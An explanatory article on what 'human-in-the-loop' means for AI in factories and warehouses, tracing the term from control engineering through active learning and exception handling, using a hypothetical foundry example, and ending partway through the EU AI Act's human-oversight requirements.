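# Human-in-the-loop in industrial AI: what it means in factories and warehouses, and why its meaning stays uncertain

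## What is the "loop", and how did a person come to be in it?

Human-in-the-loop (HITL) means that a person takes part in the working cycle of an automated system. In factories and warehouses, that system increasingly contains AI, software that has learned from data to spot faulty parts, predict breakdowns or guide a robot's arm. Companies, engineers and regulators often cite the person in the loop as a reason to consider such a system safe or acceptable, but they disagree on what the person must do to count. Some would include an engineer who corrects the software's mistakes once a month, while others would accept only a worker who approves each action before the machine takes it.

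The word "loop" probably comes from control engineering, where it has an exact meaning.

### The control loop

A cook sets an oven to 180 degrees. A sensor measures the temperature inside, say 172 degrees. The thermostat compares this with the target and, because the oven is 8 degrees too cold, switches the heating element on. The air warms, the sensor measures again, and when the temperature passes the target, the thermostat switches the element off. If someone opens the door and lets heat out, the same cycle warms the oven again, even though the thermostat can't detect that the door was opened.

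FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary from the companion site to a standard textbook on feedback, breaks the feedback cycle into sensing, computation and actuation. In an oven with a thermostat, the loop is "closed" because the temperature and the thermostat affect each other. A toaster on a timer is an open loop because it heats for two minutes whether or not the bread is burning.

A chemical plant that has to keep the liquid in a tank at a fixed level faces the same problem, and for a long time a person solved it. In *Basic Control Concepts*, a training text from the International Society of Automation (ISA), the operator reads an indicator, compares it with a remembered target (the "set point"), and adjusts a flow by hand. *Introduction to Control Loops*, course notes from the University of Alaska Fairbanks, classes this manual mode as having no feedback, because nothing connects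 the instrument to the valve. The equipment alone has no feedback, but the plant as a whole does, because the operator reads the instrument and adjusts the flow. The operator is in the loop in the most literal sense, since without someone to close it the tank overflows or runs dry.

To automate the tank, an engineer connects the level sensor to a controller and the controller to the valve. The controller subtracts the measured level from the set point to get the error, *e*, and computes a valve correction, *u*. A very common recipe is the PID controller:

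u = Kp · e + Ki · ∫e dt + Kd · de/dt

The proportional term corrects in proportion to the present error, but cannot fully remove it alone. The integral term adds up past error and keeps adjusting the correction until no error remains. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, so the correction takes into account where the error is heading. Once the engineer has chosen the three constants and the operator has entered the set point, the loop can run without a person in it.

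### From the valve to the control room

Human-factors researchers, who study how people and equipment work together, studied the operator throughout this change. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) reported on a workshop that the US National Research Council convened in 1983. They described three waves of work since the Second World War. Researchers first studied displays and controls, asking whether people could read the dial and reach the lever. They then studied the dynamics of the entire loop, treating the person and the machine as one coupled system that had to be analysed as a whole. Then computers took over moment-to-moment control, and the person's job became what the field calls supervisory control.

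In the strict sense of supervisory control, a computer closes the control loop through its own sensors and motors, while a person sets the initial conditions, makes occasional adjustments and receives information back. The name comes from an analogy with a supervisor who gives staff general directions, lets them work out the details and receives summary reports. Distance was part of the early motive. An operator on shore or on Earth reacts too late to stop a remote gripper from dropping what it holds, so the machine has to do some of the controlling itself. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) worked on this problem for underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*.

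Sheridan and Hennessy broke the supervisor's work into a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene when necessary, and learn from the experience. For the tank, an operator might decide what level the next batch needs, enter it, then watch the readings and adjust the set point slightly. When a sensor sticks, the operator switches the valve to manual, and the next week plans around the bad sensor. There are now two loops, with the computer's inside the person's. The inner loop may repeat several times a second, while the outer one takes minutes for small adjustments and much longer for the lessons that change the plan. A person can be in the outer loop and have no part in the inner one, which is the source of much later confusion.

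The role can range from very slight to very demanding. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest case is a lift attendant who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors. In the nuclear plants of their day, automatic safeguards responded first to extreme abnormalities and operators took the follow-up actions, but operators had to manage less threatening failures alone. The workshop's members acknowledged that little was known about designing such jobs. They called themselves "neophytes", and observed that government and industry seemed bound to adopt the technology "whether or not the art and science of design are ready".

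In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, described what could go wrong with automation, mainly in process industries such as chemicals and power. She argued that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they cannot think how to automate. The operator then has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails, but taking over requires the skills of someone who controls the process all the time. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. An experienced operator who has only monitored for a long time may have become inexperienced. Taking over also requires knowing what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come into the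 control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for this, but someone who has to take over suddenly from a computer doesn't have that time.

Bainbridge also knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that those operators understood their place in the loop differently from the people who designed it.

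### In, on, out of, and in command of the loop

Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, used being in the loop to mean closing it by hand. They counted as out of the loop anyone who supervises an automatic controller, monitors it for critical events, or accepts or rejects its actions. Present-day writers on AI would put most of these people in the loop or on it. Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021), in *Let Me Take Over*, describe a person in the loop as influencing every decision cycle, and a person on the loop as monitoring and intervening only as needed. Their industrial example of being on the loop is one supervisor who oversees several assembly robots and interrupts if something fails. They use "out of the loop" only for systems that act with no person involved in the operation, such as a car's emergency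 intervention when the driver would react too slowly.

| What the person does | Term in Kaber and Endsley | Common term today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads the gauge and moves the valve | In the loop | In the loop |
| Accepts or rejects each action the computer proposes | Out of the loop | In the loop |
| Watches the system run and steps in at a fault | Out of the loop | On the loop |
| Decides whether the plant uses the system at all | No term | In command |

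The second row matters most in practice, since a worker who clicks "approve" on a recommendation is a standard example of human-in-the-loop AI. Kaber and Endsley put that worker outside the loop because they were studying how people lose vigilance, manual skill and awareness of a process's state when they stop controlling it directly. Somebody who only agrees or disagrees with a computer can lose all three.

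Their remedy was to divide control into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and to assign each function to the person, the computer or both. This gave ten levels, from manual control to full automation. They tested the levels by having thirty university students eliminate coloured boxes on a screen before the boxes reached a deadline. The students eliminated considerably more boxes than under manual control when they made the plans themselves and the computer helped carry them out. They eliminated fewer when the computer also helped devise the strategy. A screen task with students is weak evidence about a refinery. But the result depended on which function the computer took, which counts against describing a person's place in the loop only by how much of the work is automated.

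The same vocabulary appears in European policy. *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by a group of experts appointed by the European Commission, names human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command as ways to achieve human oversight. It defines the first as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system", but adds that in many cases this is "neither possible nor desirable". In the case of the tank, nobody can decide on valve corrections several times a second, and a plant that slowed the controller down until somebody could would lose most of the benefit of having one.

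Their other definitions differ a little from ordinary usage. Human-on-the-loop means being able to intervene during the system's design and to monitor it once it runs. Human-in-command means being able to oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use it. This can include deciding not to use AI in some situation, or ensuring that somebody can override the system, a power that common usage gives to the person on the loop.

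Small differences in wording greatly change the person's role. On the day the guidelines came out, the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) repeated the definitions in a footnote but dropped the words "capability for" from human-in-the-loop. The original definition is met if a worker could stop the machine at every cycle, even if they never do, while the shortened one requires them to intervene every time. The omission looks more like an editing slip than a policy, and the guidelines were non-binding (legal duties came later). The law firm Pinsent Masons, explaining the expert group's terms to clients, changed "every decision cycle" to "every stage of the AI lifecycle". That wording involves the person in each phase of a project, from design to use, but leaves open whether anybody sees an individual decision.

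### The loop in machine learning

The lifecycle reading has its own technical tradition. In machine learning, a program derives its rules from examples, and people usually have to supply the right answers. Suppose a factory wants a camera to find cracks in metal castings. Inspectors label several thousand photographs as cracked or sound, engineers train a model on them, the model classifies new photographs, inspectors correct its errors, and the engineers train it again. This is also a loop with people in it, but it adjusts the model. An inspector's correction today may improve the version the factory installs next month but do nothing about a cracked casting that has already left the building.

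In *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 134 studies, Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026) trace the idea to two sources. The first is the cybernetics of the 1940s and 1950s, when Norbert Wiener and others worked out principles of feedback and argued that people must be able to observe a system and act on what they see. The second is interactive machine learning and, from the 1990s, active learning, in which the program selects the examples it most needs an expert to label, to make good use of scarce human attention. The person's role in control engineering is to keep a process where it should be, while in active learning it is to supply knowledge that the program lacks.

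Lazaros and colleagues count as human-in-the-loop any design in which human input has an operational effect on a model's development, deployment, supervision or governance. This definition covers both the inspector who labelled photographs two years ago and the operator with a hand on the stop button. Its breadth suits a survey of the literature but makes the phrase nearly useless for describing a particular factory. The reviewers concede that the field has no standardised terminology, and they excluded studies that used the phrase without specifying what the person did.

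### Which person, and whose promise

"The human" is also several people. Operators run or watch a machine, line or process during a shift. Technicians maintain and repair the equipment. Engineers design and change the production system, including its software, and managers set targets and budgets and decide what to buy. Sheridan and Hennessy's five steps can be divided among them. An engineer may plan and program, an operator monitor, and a technician intervene when a sensor fails. The learning then depends on whether the technician and the engineer talk to each other. Normally, a manager is in command. A company can therefore have people at every point of both loops even though the operator on the night shift can change very little.

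Policy-makers have also given the person in the factory an importance that control diagrams don't show. Many governments have promoted networked production, in which software uses data from sensors and machines to raise efficiency, under the label Industry 4.0. About ten years after that label appeared, the European Commission introduced Industry 5.0. Mentzas, Hribernik and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence in Industry 5.0*, describe it as a complement to Industry 4.0 that places the worker at the centre of production and aims to make industry sustainable and resilient. They say AI under Industry 4.0 had advanced without similar attention to the people working with it.

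Such a commitment concerns what work should be like and whom technology should serve, and a factory could honour it with or without a person in any control loop. Bainbridge wrote that people would remain in automated plants partly because "the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component". That is a reason for a person to be present, whatever the person can do there. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) sets a higher standard, calling oversight effective only when a person's involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes.

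A manager who says that a plant keeps a human in the loop may mean that an operator can take over the process, that inspectors correct the model's training data, or that the company intends to keep its workers at the centre of production. Each can be true without the others, and a listener can't tell from the phrase alone which one the manager means.

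## Which meanings compete in manufacturing?

A hypothetical foundry casts aluminium pump housings. A conveyor carries each housing under a camera, and a model trained on labelled photographs estimates the probability that the housing is cracked. If the estimate is below 0.1, a gate lets the housing through to the machine shop. If it is above 0.9, the gate drops the housing into a bin for remelting. Estimates in between are too uncertain to act on, so the foundry needs another way to handle those housings. An operator runs the line, an inspector knows what cracks look like, an engineer looks after the software and a manager plans the week's production.

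Any of the four could be the "human in the loop". Writers on factories use the phrase for at least six roles on a line like this, sometimes for several in the same paper. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of human involvement in AI systems, finds the same confusion across computer science, law, philosophy and psychology, and says the growing literature on human-centric AI has made it worse. In computer science, the human in the loop may be an annotator who labels training examples, whereas legal writers in Europe often equate human oversight with a person's presence in the chain of decision. At the foundry, that person would have to be at the gate, while the annotator could work from photographs in an office.

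### Approving each decision

In the strictest reading of "human-in-the-loop", the system cannot act on its verdict until a person agrees. The inspector sees the photograph, the score and the proposed verdict, and presses "accept" or "reject". This decision determines only where that housing goes. The model will score the next identical crack the same way.

Piardi, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Role of digital technologies to enhance the human integration*, come close to this reading. They place human-in-the-loop at the operational level of a factory, where software can diagnose a fault and suggest solutions, but a person remains responsible for evaluating them and making the final decision.

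In one of their own examples, though, the person inspects and the software assists, so there is no machine verdict to approve. Operators in a steel stamping plant check parts with gauges on a test bench. They used to follow paper instructions and write the results on a paper spreadsheet, and an operator who had learned a step wrongly could repeat the mistake many times before anyone noticed. Software now guides them through each check on a screen, using computer vision and augmented reality, and compiles a report with pictures of the defects. The operators took to it quickly, and quality managers said inspection had become more efficient.

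In the influential *Enabling the human in the loop*, Emmanouilidis, Pistofidis, Bertoncelj and colleagues (2019) argued that production needs to integrate human cognitive abilities rather than eliminate them. Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026), in *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, summarise the 2019 proposal as a "supervisory loop", in which the technical system puts complex data in context and recommends an action, and the operator keeps the final authority to evaluate and execute it. The operator's role therefore combines approval with feedback that refines the diagnostic models. In the foundry, the inspector's "reject" would send this housing to the bin and also help to correct the model.

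The word "supervisory" can mislead because it has two meanings here. In the supervisory control that Sheridan and Hennessy described, the computer acts and the person adjusts it from outside, whereas in the supervisory loop of the 2019 account, the computer recommends and the person acts. An engineer with the older meaning in mind would let the gate move by itself, while one who had read the 2019 account would lock it until somebody pressed a button.

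### Watching the line

The foundry could also let the gate act on every score, with 0.5 as the dividing line. The operator would have a screen showing how many housings passed and failed in the last hour, and an alarm would sound if the failure rate jumped. For most of the shift, the operator would do nothing. If something looked wrong, the operator could stop the conveyor or work the gate by hand, but by then some of the suspect housings would already be in the machine shop.

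Writers on AI commonly call this being on the loop, but manufacturing researchers often call it being in the loop. Turner, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Human in the Loop*, expect that even the most autonomous factories will at first need "humans in the loop to provide supervisory level mediation". They began by asking why anybody should be there at all, since in "lights-out" manufacturing robots do everything from raw material to finished product, and the building needs no lighting or heating for people. They concluded that in every case a person should keep oversight of critical information flows and remain an active participant.

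Their method favoured that answer, because in narrowing 868 papers to just over 100 they gave extra attention to papers likely to help them develop scenarios of human-mediated production. But the selection doesn't affect the point of one study they cite, in which an automated system for operating NASA satellites needed a significant amount of human intervention to work correctly, although its operators could not inspect how it handled the lower-level tasks. The foundry's operator would be in the same position if the screen showed the failure rate climbing from 2% to 9% but not the photographs. The operator could stop the line, but couldn't tell whether the castings had got worse or the lens was dirty.

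### Teaching the model

Watching the line doesn't make the model any better at finding cracks. For that somebody has to supply correct answers, and an inspector's time is expensive. Active learning is a way to spend it on the photographs that will help most:

1. Engineers train the model on a starting set of labelled photographs.
2. The model scores a large batch of new photographs that nobody has labelled.
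3. A selection rule picks out the few whose labels would probably improve the model most.
4. An inspector labels those few. The literature calls this person the "oracle".
5. The engineers add the new labels to the training set, retrain the model and test it on photographs kept aside for the purpose. If it does better, they install it.
6. They repeat the cycle until further labels bring too little improvement to justify the inspector's time.

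The simplest selection rule picks the photographs with the most uncertain scores. If *p* is the score for "cracked", the uncertainty is

u = 1 − max(p, 1 − p)

which is greatest at *p* = 0.5. For three housings that score 0.02, 0.48 and 0.93, *u* comes to 0.02, 0.48 and 0.07, so the inspector gets the second photograph. *Active Learning for Automated Visual Inspection of Manufactured Products* (2021) calls this "inspection by exception".

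Choosing photographs by uncertainty alone can waste the inspector's time. Twenty photographs of the same smudge on the lens might all score near 0.5, and labelling all twenty would improve the model little more than labelling one. *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (Rožanec, Montini and colleagues, 2023) repeats a recommendation that each photograph should be informative and resemble many others, and that the chosen set should span the whole range of products and faults. The choice is harder on a running line, because photographs arrive one at a time and the software may have to decide immediately whether to keep each one for labelling.

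A label can't affect a housing that has already left, and it changes the model only if the engineers decide to retrain the model and install the new version.

Emmanouilidis, Waschull and colleagues (2021), in *Human in the AI Loop in Production Environments*, tried out this role on an inspection task at Philips. The company wanted collaborative robots with cameras to take over repetitive checks of consumer products so that people could do more demanding work. The researchers had 400 images, half of good products and half of bad ones, and trained a convolutional neural network, a type of model suited to images, in three ways. Scenario A used 200 images for training, 100 for testing and 100 for validation. Scenario B added ten newly labelled images of each class. Scenario C added to the training set the 20 images on which the network had performed worst.

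| Scenario | Errors among positive verdicts | Errors among negative verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: no further human input | 6.06% | 20.41% |
| B: 20 more labelled images | 0% | 2.38% |
| C: the 20 hardest images added to training | 2.94% | 0% |

(The paper pairs true with false positives and true with false negatives, and each pair adds up to 100%, so the figures read most naturally as error rates among the network's verdicts of each kind.)

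The apparent improvement is large but rests on very few images. The error rates of 20.41% and 2.38% match ten mistakes in 49 verdicts and one in 42. The researchers also emulated the inspector's contribution by feeding the network more images that already had labels. Scenario B therefore shows that a network trained on 200 images benefits from another 20, whoever labels them. Comparing the 20 hardest images with 20 random ones would have better tested the value of choosing well. The authors call the case exploratory and claim only that even basic human engagement can notably improve performance, which is fair. They did not test how accurately a real inspector would label images at the end of a shift with other work waiting.

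Active learning also fails to correct the model when it confidently passes a defective part, which matters a good deal in a foundry. Suppose a housing has an unusual hairline crack, but the model scores it 0.01 and the gate lets it through. Because the score is confident, the selection rule never picks the photograph, the inspector never labels it, and the next version of the model is no better at finding that kind of crack. *Active Learning and Novel Model Calibration Measurements for Automated Visual Inspection* (2022) warns that the record of correct answers stays incomplete because nobody checks the defective parts that the model passed.

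*FuDU* (2026), a recent system for industrial defect detection, addresses a version of the same problem. Many inspection models mark each suspected defect on an image and give it a confidence score. Sending inspectors only the images with low-confidence defects can leave out a crack that the model missed altogether, because that crack has no score. FuDU therefore estimates uncertainty for the whole image as well as for the defects, and it outperformed leading active-learning methods in its developers' experiments. A foundry could also have inspectors label a random sample of the housings that passed, but they would mostly confirm that sound housings are sound, which is the labeling work that active learning was meant to avoid.

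### Taking the cases the machine cannot settle

The foundry can add a third exit to the gate that sends housings scoring between 0.1 and 0.9 to a bench. The inspector there gets the housing itself as well as the photograph, can turn it under a lamp, and decides whether it goes on or gets remelted, while the line keeps running. Rožanec and colleagues envisage a system like this, in which software sorts the products with confident scores and sends doubtful ones to a person for manual review. The inspector may also get an anomaly map, a picture that highlights where the defect probably is.

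Handling exceptions is easy to confuse with approval because in both cases an inspector presses a button and a housing moves. But an inspector who handles exceptions sees only the housings that the model was unsure about, and so never sees one with a hairline crack that the model confidently passed. Handling exceptions is also easy to confuse with teaching, because the inspector's verdict can also train the model if the software stores it as a label. But the inspector has to decide what happens to the housing today, even if nobody ever retrains the model.

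The thresholds determine how much the inspector controls in practice. If the engineer raises the lower one from 0.1 to 0.3, fewer housings reach the bench and more go straight to the machine shop, though the inspector's formal authority hasn't changed. The scores also may not match the actual probability of a crack, because different models spread their scores differently. Rožanec and colleagues therefore consider it paramount to calibrate them, which means adjusting the scores so that, for example, about 10% of the housings that score 0.1 are cracked.

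Exceptions can also start with a person. *Human in the Loop Control Processes in Gas Turbine Maintenance* (2017) describes workers who notice a problem with a turbine and fill in a paper incident report with a digital pen. Software digitises the report, links it to models of the turbine and of the maintenance process, and starts a recovery procedure that brings in human experts. One person therefore raises the exception and another resolves it. The evaluation was informal, so the paper is better evidence of what the designers meant by "human in the loop" than of how well the arrangement works. In automated warehouses, the person who resolves the exception may be far from the machine.

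Cimini, Pirola and colleagues, in *A Human-in-the-loop manufacturing control architecture* (2020), object that systems designed with a person in the loop or on it usually call on that person only when there is a problem. They write that this encourages the idea of a "magic human" who always makes the right decision. They would rather designers treated people's presence and behaviour as part of the system from the start. Bainbridge's operators, left with whatever the designer could not automate, had much the same complaint. The inspector who examines doubtful castings all day is a milder case than most, because the work keeps the inspector in practice.

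### The loop and the mesh

Suppose thirty doubtful housings arrive at the bench in a row, and the inspector suspects a worn mould. Replacing the mould means stopping the casting machine and delaying an order, which neither the inspector nor the operator can decide alone.

Fantini, Tavola and colleagues distinguished the human-in-the-loop from the human-in-the-mesh in *Exploring the integration of the human as a flexibility factor* (2016), a study of cyber-physical systems, which combine machinery with the software that senses and controls it. The distinction follows ISA-95, an industrial standard that sorts a factory's functions into levels. The human-in-the-loop works with the machines and their controls at levels 1 and 2. The human-in-the-mesh works at levels 3 and 4, where software connects many machines and people plan production. In *Symbiotic Integration of Human Activities in Cyber-Physical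 Systems* (2019), Fantini, Leitao and colleagues describe an operator who takes part in production and its control loop, and a manager who takes part in planning and its control loop. The operator must pay constant attention. The manager can check in occasionally but needs more sophisticated methods, such as simulating how other orders would be affected if the casting machine stopped for an hour.

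The 2016 paper counts people as in the loop if they adjust set points, command the machine directly, or serve as a source of data. It also includes anyone who acts as a "disturbance" by making errors or departing from the standard procedure, deliberately or not. An operator who leans on the conveyor and jams it is therefore in the loop. This definition makes sense to a control engineer, who includes anything that affects the process in the diagram, but it means that a person can be in the loop without having any authority in it.

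The mesh was a looser idea. The 2016 paper said it still lacked a clear definition and offered a preliminary list of activities: receiving alerts, intervening, changing the plan, and leaving traces that software could extract knowledge from. The researchers checked both categories against seven scenarios at four companies, in aerospace, cars, home appliances and industrial machinery. None of the four had such a system running yet, so the researchers mostly gathered what the companies thought they would need.

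The companies expected operators to take on more responsibility for quality and maintenance. Yet the lists of needs include "alignment of responsibility and authority" for the mesh but not for the loop. The later paper illustrates the issue with an operator at a workstation who has found a damaged part and worked out how to repair it, but may still need the manager's authorisation for the rework.

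Piardi and colleagues keep the distinction, using "loop" for the operational level and "mesh" for the managerial one. The distinction is useful, but it sorts people by their place in the company. A manager in the mesh might approve a schedule proposed by software, monitor performance figures, or handle an exception passed up by the operator. An operator in the loop can do all three on a smaller scale.

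### Being measured by the system

In the meanings described so far, the person acts on purpose, but in another line of research they are in the loop because the system measures them. At the foundry, a camera or wristband would estimate how tired the inspector is, and the software would slow the conveyor or schedule a break when the estimate passed some limit. The inspector's tiredness would change the pace of the line even if they received no message and took no deliberate action.

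Cimini and colleagues adapt an earlier taxonomy to describe four human roles. People can supply data, work out what is going on, carry out actions, and influence the system through their own physical or psychological state. They mention sensors that detect an operator's fatigue so that the system can change the rhythm of production and avoid accidents.

A simple form of the idea already works in experiments. Piardi and colleagues describe a workbench where a person and a robot share space. A light curtain detects the person's presence, and an overhead camera estimates the position of their hands. The robot slows down as they come nearer and stops if a collision looks possible. The operator can also use the hands that the system is measuring to give the robot orders. Holding up one finger makes it pause its own task and help assemble a board.

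The person who teaches the system can also be tested. When people labelled product images in the project that Rožanec and colleagues report, their accuracy fell over time, which the researchers attributed to fatigue. Predicting the decline requires knowing when a label is wrong, so they suggest mixing in artificial images for which the right answer is known. At the foundry, this would mean adding fake cracks to the inspector's queue to check whether the inspector was still paying attention. The researchers present this monitoring as a tool for well-being and quality, and it could be both, but an inspector might reasonably want to know who else sees the score.

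Pereira and colleagues looked for systems that fully implement this meaning, reviewing 39 core papers on three subjects: sensing the worker's condition, planning and scheduling the work, and letting workers respond to the system's decisions. They found no publicly documented and validated system that combines all three in an industrial setting.

They did find many of the parts. One research group fitted 43 workers in a real manufacturing environment with wearable sensors and predicted their fatigue continuously, though the predictions were much worse for demographic groups missing from the model's training data. The results went to a dashboard that could not turn them into instructions for a workstation. Another platform collects physiological and production data for managers to analyse afterwards. Some robots adapt as a worker's mental load changes, but they alter only their own behaviour,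 not the schedule. Some scheduling models account for fatigue, but they assume a standard curve or a population average, so in the foundry they would treat everyone as tired at the same time.

The survey covers peer-reviewed papers in English from 2018 onwards and leaves out proprietary systems. A large manufacturer could have built the complete loop without publishing it, but researchers have yet to validate one publicly.

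### Explaining a decision and being able to refuse it

The same survey draws a distinction that applies well beyond fatigue. Pereira and colleagues wanted to assign each body of research to one layer of a four-layer design: sense, decide, explain, and feedback. The human-in-the-loop literature didn't fit into any single layer because it "repeatedly conflates" making an automated decision understandable to the worker with giving the worker the standing to accept, override or negotiate that decision.

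A company could say it keeps the human in the loop either by explaining a decision to a worker or by letting the worker refuse it. Suppose the foundry's software moves the inspector to the packing area for the last two hours of a shift, and a screen shows the reason, which is that response times have slowed by a fifth since noon. The inspector understands this but thinks the move is a mistake, because packing means lifting. If the screen has only an "OK" button, the inspector can't refuse the move. If it has a "refuse" button but shows no reason, the inspector has little to go on when deciding whether to use it.

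The survey's example of a good explanation shows how easily the two meanings are confused. Common techniques report which variables most influenced a prediction, which helps a data scientist but not an operator. Pereira and colleagues would replace "variable X1 drives fatigue" with an instruction to lower the bench. The instruction is clearer, but it is still an order. They recognize this, and write that telling operators how uncertain a system is does no good if the operators have no authority to act on it.

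It is hard to judge how common the confusion is because the survey doesn't count the papers that show it. The survey's search terms also required each paper to mention something like fatigue, ergonomic risk or mental load. This favors research that measures workers, where it is easy to forget to ask them anything. In work on visual inspection, the two often occur together. The anomaly map that Rožanec and colleagues describe explains where the model found a fault and goes to an inspector whose job is to decide.

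### Having a say in how the system works

In the sixth role, people help shape the system before the line exists. The engineer brings a proposal and some trial results to a meeting. The inspector says which cracks matter and which are only surface marks, and the operator asks who will see the fatigue data. Their input can change the design or lead the foundry not to install the system at all.

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) uses the phrase in this way, though not about factories in particular. It extends the loop to "loops" of requirements, design, development, deployment, use, operations and governance. The 2021 paper by Emmanouilidis and colleagues does something similar for production, listing ways people can aid AI that range from defining the problem and labelling data to judging whether the system's assumptions still hold in operation. One item, "choose 'costs'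 for outcomes", may matter more than anything the inspector does at the bench.

Take a gate with only two exits and a well-calibrated score *p*. If scrapping a sound housing costs *S* and letting a cracked one through costs *M*, then scrapping is the cheaper choice on average when

p · M > (1 − p) · S, that is, when p > S / (S + M)

With *S* at €20 and *M* at €180, the gate should scrap every housing that scores above 0.1. But €180 may cover only the replacement pump. If the inspector knows that a leak can also ruin the customer's motor, and *M* is really nearer €1,980, the threshold drops to about 0.01. Mentioning this in a meeting would then change the verdict from pass to scrap for every later housing that scores between 0.01 and 0.1.

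The inspector may not get to make that remark. The lists distinguish domain experts from specialists in data and AI, but a domain expert could also be a quality manager who hasn't touched a casting for years. Participation can also mean anything from filling in a questionnaire to holding a veto. Pereira and colleagues include both consultation before deployment and a chance to override a decision before it takes effect in their proposed design. They say that trials, which have not yet been run, must test whether either one protects workers' autonomy.

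### Jidoka, or why anyone should have to watch

People in a much older manufacturing tradition see some of these roles as a sign of a problem. Jidoka is the Toyota principle that a machine should detect when something has gone wrong, stop by itself and call a person. It goes back about a hundred years, to a loom that stopped when a thread broke, so that one worker could look after many looms without watching them constantly.

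Under jidoka, three cracked housings in a row would stop the foundry's conveyor and switch on a light. The operator would look for the cause in the mould or the furnace, fix it, and only then restart the line. An exception handler, by contrast, sorts doubtful housings one by one while the line keeps producing more of them.

On this view, a machine that needs constant watching has something wrong with it. In *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI*, a review of research on trust in robots, de Souza, Sousa and colleagues (2025) write that, under this principle, human supervision of an automated system indicates poor machine maintenance and poor work organisation. They cite a 2007 work by Krijnen, so this is a second-hand statement of Toyota's thinking. They also report that advocates of human-in-the-loop automation claim the reverse, that human supervision leads to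 better maintenance and better-organised work. They offer no measurements for either side. They themselves suggest separating people from machines in simple, routine tasks and keeping human judgement for decisions where ethics or context matter.

Stopping the line automatically depends on detecting the failure. A broken thread goes slack, and a simple mechanism can detect that. When the model gives a cracked housing a score of 0.01, there is no comparable signal, so the line keeps running and the fault reaches the customer. Jidoka as a method of stopping therefore works badly for the errors that matter most in AI inspection, unless the foundry adds an independent check, such as a pressure test further down the line that halts production when a housing leaks.

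Its objection to watching holds up better. An operator watching a screen of pass rates wouldn't notice the hairline crack either, so a foundry would need a pressure test to catch it.

| Role in the foundry | When the person acts | What the person can decide | What the role is for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approver | Before each housing moves | Whether to accept the model's verdict on that housing | Catching errors before they take effect |
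| Monitor | At any moment while the line runs | Whether to stop the line or take over by hand | Limiting the damage from a fault |
| Teacher | After the photograph, often after the housing has gone | The correct label, though engineers decide whether to retrain | Improving later versions of the model |
| Exception handler | When the score falls between the thresholds | What happens to that housing | Settling doubtful cases while the line keeps running |
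| Measured worker | All the time, without meaning to | Nothing, unless the design includes a right to refuse | Fitting the pace of work to the person's condition |
| Participant in design | Before installation and at later reviews | Anything from a comment on the thresholds to a veto on the system | Fitting the system to the work and the people who do it |
| For comparison: jidoka | After the machine has stopped | What to repair and when to restart | Removing the cause of the fault |

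## What do laws and standards require of the person?

The EU's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, requires human oversight only for "high-risk" AI systems, and a system's risk class depends mainly on what it is for. An EU foundry whose software only sorts good castings from bad may give its inspector any of the roles above, or none, without breaching the Act. If the foundry also buys software that assigns jobs to workers based on how fast they have been working, it will have to appoint a competent person to oversee that software.

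Having a person in the loop doesn't change a system's risk class. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), which cover the Act's list of sensitive uses, explain that human involvement cannot alter a system's purpose, so a supplier can't exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". A person's part in the work matters only as evidence that the software does a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The Act requires human oversight once a system is classed as high-risk.

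### When a factory system is high-risk

A factory system can be high-risk because of its role in machine safety or because of its effect on workers' jobs.

To count as high-risk on safety grounds, an AI system must be a safety component of a regulated product, such as a machine, or be such a product itself. The law on that product must also require an outside body to assess it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this second condition broadly, so a product can meet it even if the law also lets the manufacturer do its own assessment against official standards.

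Software is a safety component if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce danger to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The guidelines give the example of a vision system that stops a robot when somebody enters its cell. They also include software that tunes a gas appliance to save energy, if a software fault could produce carbon monoxide. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to make clear that software used solely for the non-safety aspects of quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

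In employment, the Act covers AI that decides the terms of somebody's work, promotion or dismissal, monitors or evaluates performance, or allocates tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits. Whether software that allocates tasks is covered depends on the data it uses. The European Commission gives the example of a retail or logistics company whose scheduler is high-risk because it ranks workers by punctuality, missed shifts, refusals and managers' ratings, then gives the best performers the most important shifts. According to the draft guidelines, a scheduler that considers only who is available and who holds a forklift permit is generally not high-risk.

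Whether a system is high-risk also depends on who receives its results. A system that warns a worker about a parcel heading to the wrong address falls outside the high-risk class if it alerts only that worker and doesn't pressure anyone to work faster. A manufacturer's software that compiles attendance records into monthly reports falls within the listed area but is exempt because it doesn't score or flag anyone.

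### What the design must allow

Article 14 sets the duty on design. The European Commission's *Article 14* page carries the current text, under which people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The supplier, which the Act calls the provider, must build in suitable measures or identify measures for the customer to take, in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. "As appropriate and proportionate", the overseer must be able to:

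- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

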